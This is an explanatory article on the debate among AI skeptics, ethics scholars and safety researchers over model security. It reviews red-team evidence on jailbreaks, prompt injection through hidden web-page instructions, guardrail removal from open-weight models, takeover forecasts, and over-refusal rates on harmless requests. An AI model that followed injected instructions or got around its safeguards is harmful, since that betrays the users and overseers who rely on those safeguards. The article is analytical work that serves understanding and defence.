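# Where AI skeptics and AI safety researchers agree and disagree about model security

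## Who are the three groups, and why do they distrust one another?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI models that write text, produce software and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a user's computer. Model security is how well a model and the system around it resist misuse and manipulation and keep the model within the limits its developer set. Three groups criticize it. AI skeptics hold that the industry oversells what its products can do. AI ethics scholars study harms that AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions no one is accountable for. AI safety researchers work to prevent severe accidents, misuse or loss of control, often out of concern about human extinction. All three groups accuse the companies of carelessness, and for years they have also accused one another of making matters worse.

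### Who belongs where

The best-known skeptics doubt AI for different reasons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models cannot reason reliably. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the term "artificial intelligence". She said on KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that it names no coherent set of technologies and that people have used it to raise money since 1955. She was still critical in January 2026, when, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she translated the companies' use of "AI" as "venture capitalists, please give us money". Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, argues that AI companies spend far more than their products will earn.

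Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are hard to classify. They became known for debunking bad products in a newsletter called AI Snake Oil, which they have since renamed AI as Normal Technology. In it, they tell readers not to mistake them for AI skeptics, because they expect AI to have profound effects and compare it to electricity. They write that only in Silicon Valley could this pass for a skeptical view. But they doubt that AI will soon escape human control, so they side with the skeptics in most arguments about risk.

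Among the ethics scholars, Timnit Gebru is known for work with Joy Buolamwini showing that facial analysis software did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The sociologist Alondra Nelson led the White House science office when it published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, ran Twitter's algorithmic ethics team and later organized public tests of AI models.

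Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped make today's models possible, is the most prominent of the safety researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). FAR.AI, a nonprofit in California, looks for weaknesses in models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests companies' models, often before release. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) draws papers on AI safety from a list of organizations that includes these two as well as Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the safety literature therefore comes from the companies whose security is in question, and the field's critics hold that against it.

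The three groups overlap. Marcus has signed a safety group's open letter alongside Bengio. Bender wrote her most famous paper with Gebru, and her book *The AI Con* with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who is research director at Gebru's institute, so she belongs as much with the ethics scholars as with the skeptics. Some safety researchers work inside the companies hoping to make them more careful, while Kokotajlo gave up on that.

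Some security specialists belong to no camp, and all three groups use their findings in arguments. Nicholas Carlini has spent about a decade breaking the defenses of machine-learning systems, at Google and then at Anthropic. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. Bruce Schneier is a cryptographer who has explained security to the public since the 1990s.

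In their essay *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023), Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders sorted the debate into "doomsayers" such as Bengio, "reformers" such as Chowdhury, and "warriors", who talk of national security and China. Although Schneier belongs to no camp, he and Sanders sided with the reformers on present harms and called the doomsayers' warnings hype. They also thought civilization "big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time".

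### Six terms, and a homework helper

Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework chatbot built on a company's model. The chatbot should give hints and never write the essay.

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop harmful output or actions, such as training the model to refuse, filtering the text that goes in or out, or monitoring accounts for unusual activity. The helper's guardrails are whatever makes it decline when a pupil asks for a finished essay. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent, such as a wording that gets the helper to write the essay anyway.

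In a prompt injection, the pupil does nothing wrong. For example, the helper might read a web page about volcanoes for the pupil, where someone has hidden a line telling AI models to praise a brand of pencil. The pupil then gets a paragraph about pencils. This can happen because the model receives the pupil's request and the web page as one stream of text and can't reliably tell whose words count as instructions.

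Red teaming means attacking a system to find such faults. The school might pay two older pupils to spend a week before term trying to get the helper to write essays for them. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers and users intend. A well-aligned helper tells a pupil that the last paragraph is weak, whereas one trained on ratings from people who liked praise may call it brilliant. Alignment overlaps with model security because alignment training also produces the refusals, but filters and account checks sit outside the model.

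An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. If the helper is built on such a model, the school can retrain it on its own textbooks without asking permission, but a pupil with a good computer can also retrain it to stop refusing requests.

### From the parrots paper to the pause letter

The quarrel took shape around a paper that came out more than a year before ChatGPT. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models could be too big. They argued that companies were training models on more text than anyone could check for prejudice, that this used a lot of energy, and that readers would mistake the fluent output for the words of someone who meant them. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the parrot strings likely words together without regard to meaning. They wanted researchers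 to explore directions other than ever larger models. Google, where Gebru co-led the AI ethics team, objected to the paper before publication, and Gebru lost her job in the dispute, though the company called it a resignation. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it, as did Marcus, according to The Decoder. Bengio's reasons had much to do with security. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* describes a press conference where he asked for "better guardrails", sturdier models and a way for auditors to verify that they are safe.

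The letter cited twelve pieces of research, including the parrots paper. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the parrots paper's four authors, objected that the letter set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. She said that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Her co-author Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".

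The letter also cited work by Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, whose complaint fits neither side's caricature of the other. She had argued that AI systems already in use could influence decisions about nuclear war and climate change. On that view, AI can add to the danger of a catastrophe without coming near human intelligence, and researchers don't have to choose between studying present systems and preventing disaster.

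The institute's funding added to the suspicion. The Musk Foundation was its largest listed donor, having given about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. He also said that citing a paper implied only that its authors would endorse the sentence that cited it, not the whole letter.

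On March 31 the four researchers who wrote the parrots paper responded jointly through DAIR, Gebru's institute. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames "people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labor practices. A longer passage, reproduced in Axbom's *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023), criticizes the institute behind the letter as longtermist, meaning that its philosophy gives great weight to the very distant future. The four say that such a letter from that institute did not surprise them, but the number of computing professionals who had signed it dismayed them. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering and hype drowned these out.

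Two months later, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). People who already suspected that talk of doom was good for AI companies could now point to two company heads who had signed.

### The charge of distraction

The journal *Nature* made the charge bluntly in a June 2023 editorial, telling people in the headline to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, called the extinction scenario a "ghost story".

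This heading covers several complaints, and one can be right even if another is wrong. The simplest is that rogue superintelligence takes up time legislators could spend on software that wrongly denies people benefits. Bender and Hanna add that warnings about AI also advertise it, because saying that a system might kill everyone implies that it is very powerful. Bender therefore calls doomerism "another kind of AI hype". She also objects to language that treats the software as the actor, because it hides the people who built and sold the system. This objection applies directly to security. If a chatbot hands out something dangerous, she would ask who released it in that state, and talk of what the AI "wanted" makes that question harder to raise.

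The safety side answered the first complaint on the same day as the Stochastic Parrots reply, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning" and said that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for US action against misleading claims about AI. On hype, it conceded that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would come, but argued that the stakes if it was right justified acting anyway. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a similar argument to Reuters, saying that it is sensible to prepare for events that look unlikely but would be devastating.

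The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gave a fuller defense of the safety side in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), and he is open about favoring that side. He had expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but by his reading, the calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Apart from the odd snide remark, the closest he found to such a call from the safety side was a comparison by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who ranked takeover by AI as the graver threat but said that bias needs urgent attention too.

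Häggström then questions the complaint's assumption that the attention and money available for work on AI's effects on society are fixed. If worry about extinction draws new people to the whole subject, some of them may end up working on bias. He cites a tally by Grunewald in which attention and resources for AI ethics rose over the rest of 2023, after the two open letters. He grants that this proves little about causes. GPT-4 was released the same spring, and interest in AI of all kinds would probably have risen without the letters.

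Häggström thinks the central question is whether the danger exists. If Whittaker is right that it is a ghost story, then money spent on preventing it is wasted whether or not it distracts anyone. He argues that she is wrong because people can build machines that far surpass humans in the abilities that matter for taking control, they may do so before long, and such a machine may pursue goals that leave no room for human welfare unless someone solves the alignment problem first. He complains that ethics scholars who dismiss this argument seldom say which step fails.

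That complaint is fair for some of them, but other critics do name a step they dispute. Schneier and Sanders repeat the roboticist Rodney Brooks's reply that the dangers will not arrive suddenly, so people will have time to change course. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the limits on an AI system's power lie largely outside the system, in institutions and physical bottlenecks, so smarter software cannot remove them.

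### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Researchers can test the claim about attention, at least for the general public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The two political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance.

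The researchers put each participant in one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

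As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction charge, however, is about concern over present harms, and the table shows how much the extinction headlines changed ratings of that concern. Its last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested; researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

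| Study | Rating of present harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

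Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only statistically significant one. The exception is in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance. If the drop were real, it would support the critics. It did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and had every participant rate all the statements, whereas the earlier studies had used one per category.

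Participants also rated present harms higher than extinction for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read, and rated the two about equally for impact. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate should not be "either-or".

This is decent evidence that extinction stories do not make the public care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the critics' main concerns. Five headlines in one sitting are far less exposure than years of news coverage. The experiments also didn't test decisions made with limited time or money, such as awarding grants, drafting a law or choosing speakers for a Senate forum. Bender's complaints about advertising and blame would still apply even if nobody's concern for present harms had changed.

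### Two rival forecasts

Two texts published in April 2025 became standard references in the argument about AI's future. One of them, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, improves itself and surpasses humans within a few years, with effects greater than those of the Industrial Revolution. In one of the scenario's two endings, humanity dies.

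In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI may transform society as electricity did, but slowly, because benefits and dangers arise when people use a system, not when a lab develops it. They mean this as a description, a prediction and a recommendation that people treat AI as a technology they can steer and focus on how they deploy it.

Hanna cited *AI 2027* on KQED as a sign that the people who warn about AI and the people who sell it are often the same, and said that its lead author, Kokotajlo, works at OpenAI. He had left in protest the year before. Her wider point is still right, since many alignment researchers are paid by the industry, but her mistake obscured the low opinion of OpenAI that she and Kokotajlo shared.

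The two teams of forecasters get on better. They have debated each other repeatedly, and Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's technical predictions from 2021 "eerily accurate", though they think he got the social effects wrong, which he has conceded. Carlini has brought the two teams together to write a joint statement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would call this "critical bridging", in which opponents set out where they differ and look for work they can share. They contrast it with "radical confrontation", in which each side tries to discredit the other, with refusing to engage, and with attending the same conference but talking past one another. They warn that avoiding the argument preserves stereotypes, such as that all safety researchers are committed longtermists or that AI ethics is only about fair algorithms.

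The two sides are polite to each other but still disagree. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's team says the biggest disagreement is over its expectation that AI will enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard that as the crux, because they think even a self-improving AI would run into obstacles that better software cannot remove.

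Another of their disputes matters more for model security. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that this does not look especially hard. Kokotajlo's team lists that among six beliefs it rejects. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a model with bad tendencies can still be safe to use as long as the filters, permissions and monitoring around it keep working. The opposing view implies that those defenses will work only temporarily at best, because a capable enough model will find a way past them.

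## Do they agree that any model can be jailbroken?

Skeptics, ethics scholars, safety researchers and AI companies could all agree that nobody has shown that any deployed frontier model, meaning one of the most capable on the market, resists every determined attacker. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July, that universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question.

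The claim that any model can be jailbroken can be true even if some models are hard to jailbreak and some haven't been jailbroken yet. Anthropic, for example, reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5.1. But failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists, and nobody knows how to prove that a large model has none left.

People often go further and claim that companies can never fix jailbreaks, and that guardrails therefore achieve nothing. Both claims are disputed, and neither divides skeptics neatly from safety researchers. The first depends largely on what "fix" means. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), the latter the head of FAR.AI, write that guardrails are not robust, but also that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it. They see no contradiction,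 because fixing a single jailbreak is routine, while no company has fixed them all. The second claim is hard to reconcile with how long professional attackers now need to get past the best guardrails.

### Two years of British break-ins

The longest public record of such attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, summarized two years of work in a December 2025 talk. His team looks for universal jailbreaks that would help someone through a harmful project over many exchanges, so a single offensive reply doesn't count. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, said that the team had jailbroken every model it had tried.

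He measured resistance by how long his team needed, which he called a "pretty rough metric". The times varied enormously.

| What differed between the two tests | Faster break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (two models, six months apart) | about 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Type of request (same model) | about 10 minutes, for harmful requests outside biology | about 5 hours, for biological misuse |
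| Developer (recent models) | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The first row is the best evidence that guardrails can improve. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, both tests concerned biological misuse. The testers broke the older model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent their own for the newer one. The hours listed are for people who break models professionally, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. But once the testers had a universal jailbreak, the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no guardrails.

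The second row helps explain why people disagree about how secure models are. Someone who reads a company's results on bioweapons and someone who reads screenshots on social media may both be right about the same model. Davies attributed the difference to companies' decision to defend especially well against a narrow set of requests. Biological weapons are a central worry of safety researchers. The difference gives some support to the ethics scholars' complaint that companies favor spectacular dangers over everyday ones, although the institute adds that requests with few innocent uses may be easier to block.

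Open-weight models do much worse, because users can remove the guardrails and the developer cannot repair a copy on someone else's computer.

### Do smarter models resist better?

The institute found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks. Some researchers had hoped that the problem would fade as models improved, because a clever enough model would recognize what an attacker was trying to do. The institute compared a range of models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they withstood attacks that people had devised in a public competition, which it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. The R² was 0.097, meaning that GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

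R² measures how much of the variation in one quantity a straight-line relationship with another can account for. It ranges from 0, where a model's science score would not help predict its resistance, to 1, where the score would predict resistance exactly. Here R² is 0.097, so differences in science scores account for just under 10% of the variation in resistance. The corresponding correlation is about 0.31, so the more capable models did resist a little better, but there were many exceptions.

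The other 90% includes chance, quirks of the competition and every other difference between models, and the figure doesn't separate them. The institute believes that the main factor is how much effort a company puts into its defenses, but it bases this on its work with developers and on the fact that resistance rose most where they had invested, not on this figure. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on protecting them, which could partly explain even the weak correlation that the institute found.

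### What changed in 2026

The institute later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its defenses several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that it took about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest ChatGPT that May.

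Six hours is about how long it took to jailbreak a model for biological misuse in 2025, when jailbreaks for other harmful requests took ten minutes. OpenAI had apparently begun to defend against hacking as seriously as against bioweapons, though the comparison is loose because Davies did not say how many of the ten-minute requests involved hacking.

GPT-5.6 followed in July. In every round of testing, the institute found new universal jailbreaks for hacking and reported them for OpenAI to repair. The testers often needed only hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to lose none of its skill. They had help that a criminal would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and a view of the monitoring system's reasoning. OpenAI had worked on mitigating the reported jailbreaks by launch, but the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

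OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks before repairs and on none afterward. The institute's results show that the drop to zero applies only to that attack.

The same month, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them. The testers used a toolkit that combined known kinds of attack and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking, and they estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find one. For Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, the estimate was $58 across every field tested and $24 for hacking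 alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, and estimated that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything in FAR.AI's toolkit, while British government experts broke models from the same family within hours. These results are compatible because FAR.AI's prices assume a low-effort attacker, whereas the British experts adapt their attacks as they learn, and they could see parts of the defenses. FAR.AI warns that its leaderboard is "not a clean bill of health". It held back some attacks, and it found that for some models an expert could find ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A few days later, Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote that someone had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

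Whether a model counts as jailbroken can depend heavily on the definition, as Fable 5 shows. According to SecurityWeek, claims of a successful jailbreak emerged soon after its launch, and Anthropic disputed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the incident as an "alleged narrow" jailbreak, limited to hacking. A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous, but it differs from a universal one, and a headline that a model "has been jailbroken" could mean either. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* that testers from the US Commerce Department agree that its safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of the testers' view, and safeguards can be that strong without being unbreakable.

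In September the pattern seemed to change. Four private red teams attacked GPT-6 Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require the model to give forbidden help without losing its abilities. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks on software, and that the company took measures against them. OpenAI also repeats in the card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning. The card's account of the jailbreak testing doesn't mention any by the UK institute, the team with the best record of breaking in. Astra's results are encouraging, but they would be stronger evidence if Davies's team had also tried and failed. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2, whose system card dates from November.

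The 2026 figures show that the best-defended models have become harder to break and are now much harder to break than the worst. Nothing in these figures contradicts the claim that any model can be jailbroken, so all three groups could still accept it.

### Why do jailbreaks persist?

Marcus and other skeptics reason from how language models work. He has long argued that these models pick up patterns in text without forming a dependable picture of what the text is about. One of his examples is that models could recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. Applied to guardrails, the argument is that training shows a model many requests it should refuse, and the model learns what such requests look like but not the rule behind them, so a request that looks different enough gets through. A request can be worded in endless ways, and blocking one wording does not block the others.

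The chess example is dated. OpenAI reports that Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so a general inability to reason no longer explains much about why jailbreaks work. But the argument doesn't need that premise, since a model could reason very well and still have learned its refusals superficially. If so, one would expect capability to be a poor predictor of resistance to jailbreaks, as the institute found.

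Safety researchers tend to treat jailbreaks as a security problem like many others. Attackers and defenders both improve, and a company that spends more on defense holds out longer. Davies credits most of the progress he has seen to targeted investment in defenses, such as extra training against attacks and separate programs that check conversations for harmful content. But each time defenders advanced, his own team devised a more sophisticated attack, and he thinks that against dedicated adversaries the field is "a long way from cracking it".

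FAR.AI sounds more hopeful, calling security "a choice, not a limit of technology". Its evidence supports the more modest claim that the weakest developers could catch up with the strongest, since every weakness it found belonged to a known class for which another company already had a defense. The evidence doesn't show whether the strongest developers could ever stop every attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not side with the skeptics here. Their *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) calls jailbreaks "potentially fixable", and Davies would not go that far. They said little more about jailbreaks because they were making a point they considered more fundamental, that much misuse doesn't require one. For example, a model can write a persuasive email without any information about whether the link in it leads to a shop or a scam. They thought people could always find some way to misuse a model,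 but they also wrote that they were not calling red teaming or alignment useless. So even the industry's critics do not all agree with either of the stronger claims.

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. A skeptic can accept the jump from ten minutes to seven hours, because a company can put better filters around a model that understands nothing. Falling for a trick also doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding, since con artists can trick bank clerks who know the rules on handing out account details.

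Unfamiliar attacks make a better test because, if a model has learned only what forbidden requests look like, training it against some attacks should help little against very different ones. OpenAI ran tests of this kind on Astra without the product's outer filters. In one, half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of the training. In another, the attackers adapted over several turns and differed a good deal from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models in both. On a set of hacking jailbreaks described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

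This supports the engineering explanation, though less strongly than it would appear from the numbers. OpenAI chose the attackers, and it acknowledges that the prompts in the first set came from programs built to beat its earlier models, which made those models look worse. The evidence would be more convincing if the model resisted a new kind of attack that outsiders invented after training had ended.

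False alarms are another clue to whether a system grasps a rule or only matches patterns. A system that grasps the rule should refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, while one that matches patterns will tend to refuse more of both. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Anthropic also admits that a new filter for Fable 5 flags innocent coding requests more often. These results support the skeptics only a little, since Astra's gain on harmful requests was much larger than its loss on harmless ones. They also don't separate the model's own refusals from the filters' blocks.

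The trend in how long it takes to jailbreak new models could eventually settle more than either of these. If engineering is closing the gap, Davies's team should need longer with each generation, even as its own methods improve. The public figures do not yet show that. The team took over seven hours in 2025, six hours for GPT-5.5, and "within hours" for GPT-5.6, but these are hard to compare because the first test concerned biology and the others hacking, and OpenAI gave the testers unusual access to GPT-5.6. The evidence would favor the skeptics if models still broke within hours after several more years of rising spending, and the safety researchers if the same experts failed for months, including on requests outside biology and hacking.

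### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker harms the user by hiding instructions in content the model reads. The resulting action may look innocent. For example, forwarding a document is fine if the user asked for it but theft if a web page did. A model that refuses every request that looks harmful could therefore still follow the hidden instructions, so it also has to track where each instruction came from.

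Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but language models do not separate the two. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may therefore never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, so the comparison could mislead people.

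A leading skeptic, independent security experts and a major AI laboratory had reached similar conclusions. Schneier wrote in August 2025 that no AI agent (a model that acts on a user's behalf) was secure against these attacks, and he later argued that general protection is impossible with today's language models. Marcus, writing with the security researcher Nathan Hamiel, called coding agents a security nightmare. OpenAI, which sells such agents, said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams on the web.

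They disagree about how much partial progress is worth, and there has been a lot of it. The table gives OpenAI's scores against known prompt injections, where 1 would mean the model resisted all of them. The first test covers outside services connected to the model. The second uses stronger attacks on web search and the model's use of other software.

| Model | Connected services | Search and other software |
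|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

OpenAI has since dropped both tests as too easy. It now uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it also uses to train its models. Resistance to hidden instructions from GPT-Red rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the failure rate fell from nearly 4% to about 0.2%. A test by Gray Swan was harder. It used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's public competitions, and a model failed a scenario if any of 15 attempts succeeded. Astra failed an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

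Progress has not been steady across the industry. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers in Norway list weaker protection against prompt injection among the ways Anthropic's Mythos 5 got worse.

Willison would not be satisfied with Astra's scores either. He has written that in web security, stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade, because attackers can keep trying until they find the other 5%. At a failure rate of 0.2%, a criminal who showed an agent hidden instructions 1,000 times could expect about two successes. OpenAI's comparison with scams implies a different standard, since banks and their customers accept some fraud and try to limit the losses. That standard is reasonable for an agent that books restaurant tables, but much less so for one that can empty a company's bank account, because a single success may be all the criminal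 needs.

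## What do they think guardrails are good for?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that criminals could misuse a model even if nobody could jailbreak it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they compare developers who want a misuse-proof model to someone trying to build a computer useless to criminals. Many safety researchers want stronger guardrails, while many security specialists complain that the existing ones interfere with their work. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model after a report that researchers had got past its guardrails, which gave them all a real case to argue about.

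### The harmless half of a phishing attack

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a pretext for opening a harmful link or attachment. Suppose the criminal asks a model to write an email telling an accountant that a project deadline has moved to Friday and that the new schedule is attached. Colleagues send each other messages like this all the time. The harm is in the attachment or the linked web page, which the criminal adds afterward and never shows to the model. The model therefore has the same information it would have if an honest project manager had asked, so it must either write both emails or refuse both. Refusing both would make it of little use in an office.

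More training wouldn't help, because the request doesn't include the fact that makes it harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem with disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could therefore get accurate news summaries from a perfectly truthful model and add the misleading context separately.

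They conclude that most defenses against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. These can check the link, which the model never saw, and they work just as well on emails written by people. They make exceptions for material that is wrong to produce however it is used. Sexual images of children are the clearest case, and copyrighted text that a model has memorized is another.

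They also see promise in account monitoring. A company that runs its own model can look back over hundreds of requests from one customer and learn much more than it could from a single request. The prospect of a ban or prosecution may also deter some people. Since monitoring is itself a guardrail, they object mainly to refusals, not to guardrails in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that treating safety as a property of models is convenient for AI companies, because a company could then declare its model safe, release it, and owe nothing unless the guardrails failed. Their own view could also sound like an excuse for these companies, since it leaves much of the work of protection to email providers, social networks and the public. But they argue that developers who profit from AI's beneficial uses should bear some of the costs of its misuse. That position should appeal to ethics scholars,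 who want companies to answer for what they sell, though Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the law has no tool to enforce it.

### Testing the argument on three cases

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, replied that safety is sometimes a model property. He thought Narayanan and Kapoor had made important points and some incorrect ones. In his view, some protections belong in the model, and others in the product around it or the setting where people use it. He thought choosing among these takes skill and blanket statements ruling one out don't help. The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is a blanket statement, but the text is milder, so the disagreement is largely about how many exceptions there are.

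The example of phishing supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, for the reasons they give. The example of sexual images of children supports O'Keefe's, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree with him about it. They originally listed another exception, sexual images made without the subject's consent. A reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the subject consented, so these images are like phishing. They accepted the correction, but added that many developers refuse to generate any nudes and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. Their reasoning implies that a refusal can be worthwhile even when the model lacks context, as long as it does little harm to the innocent people it turns away, which is close to O'Keefe's view.

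Biological weapons fall in between. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that information on creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Someone stuck on one of these steps would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory biology. A model would have to refuse to assist with any bioengineering to guarantee that it never helped such a person.

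This is convincing for ordinary laboratory questions, but much less so for a request for detailed instructions on making a human pathogen deadlier, because the danger is plain from the text and few honest people need the answer. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Position* and would rule out such help in any context. They want developers to treat hard limits like this as a separate goal from alignment, because alignment makes allowances for context and attackers can exploit those allowances. They don't expect training alone to enforce the limits, so they would also filter the training data and put further checks around the finished product. Each layer has weaknesses that the others may cover.

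The British tests support having a guardrail against biological misuse, since the same model's safeguards took far longer to break for those requests than for other harmful ones. O'Keefe is right about the few requests that are obviously dangerous, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the related laboratory questions, which are far more common.

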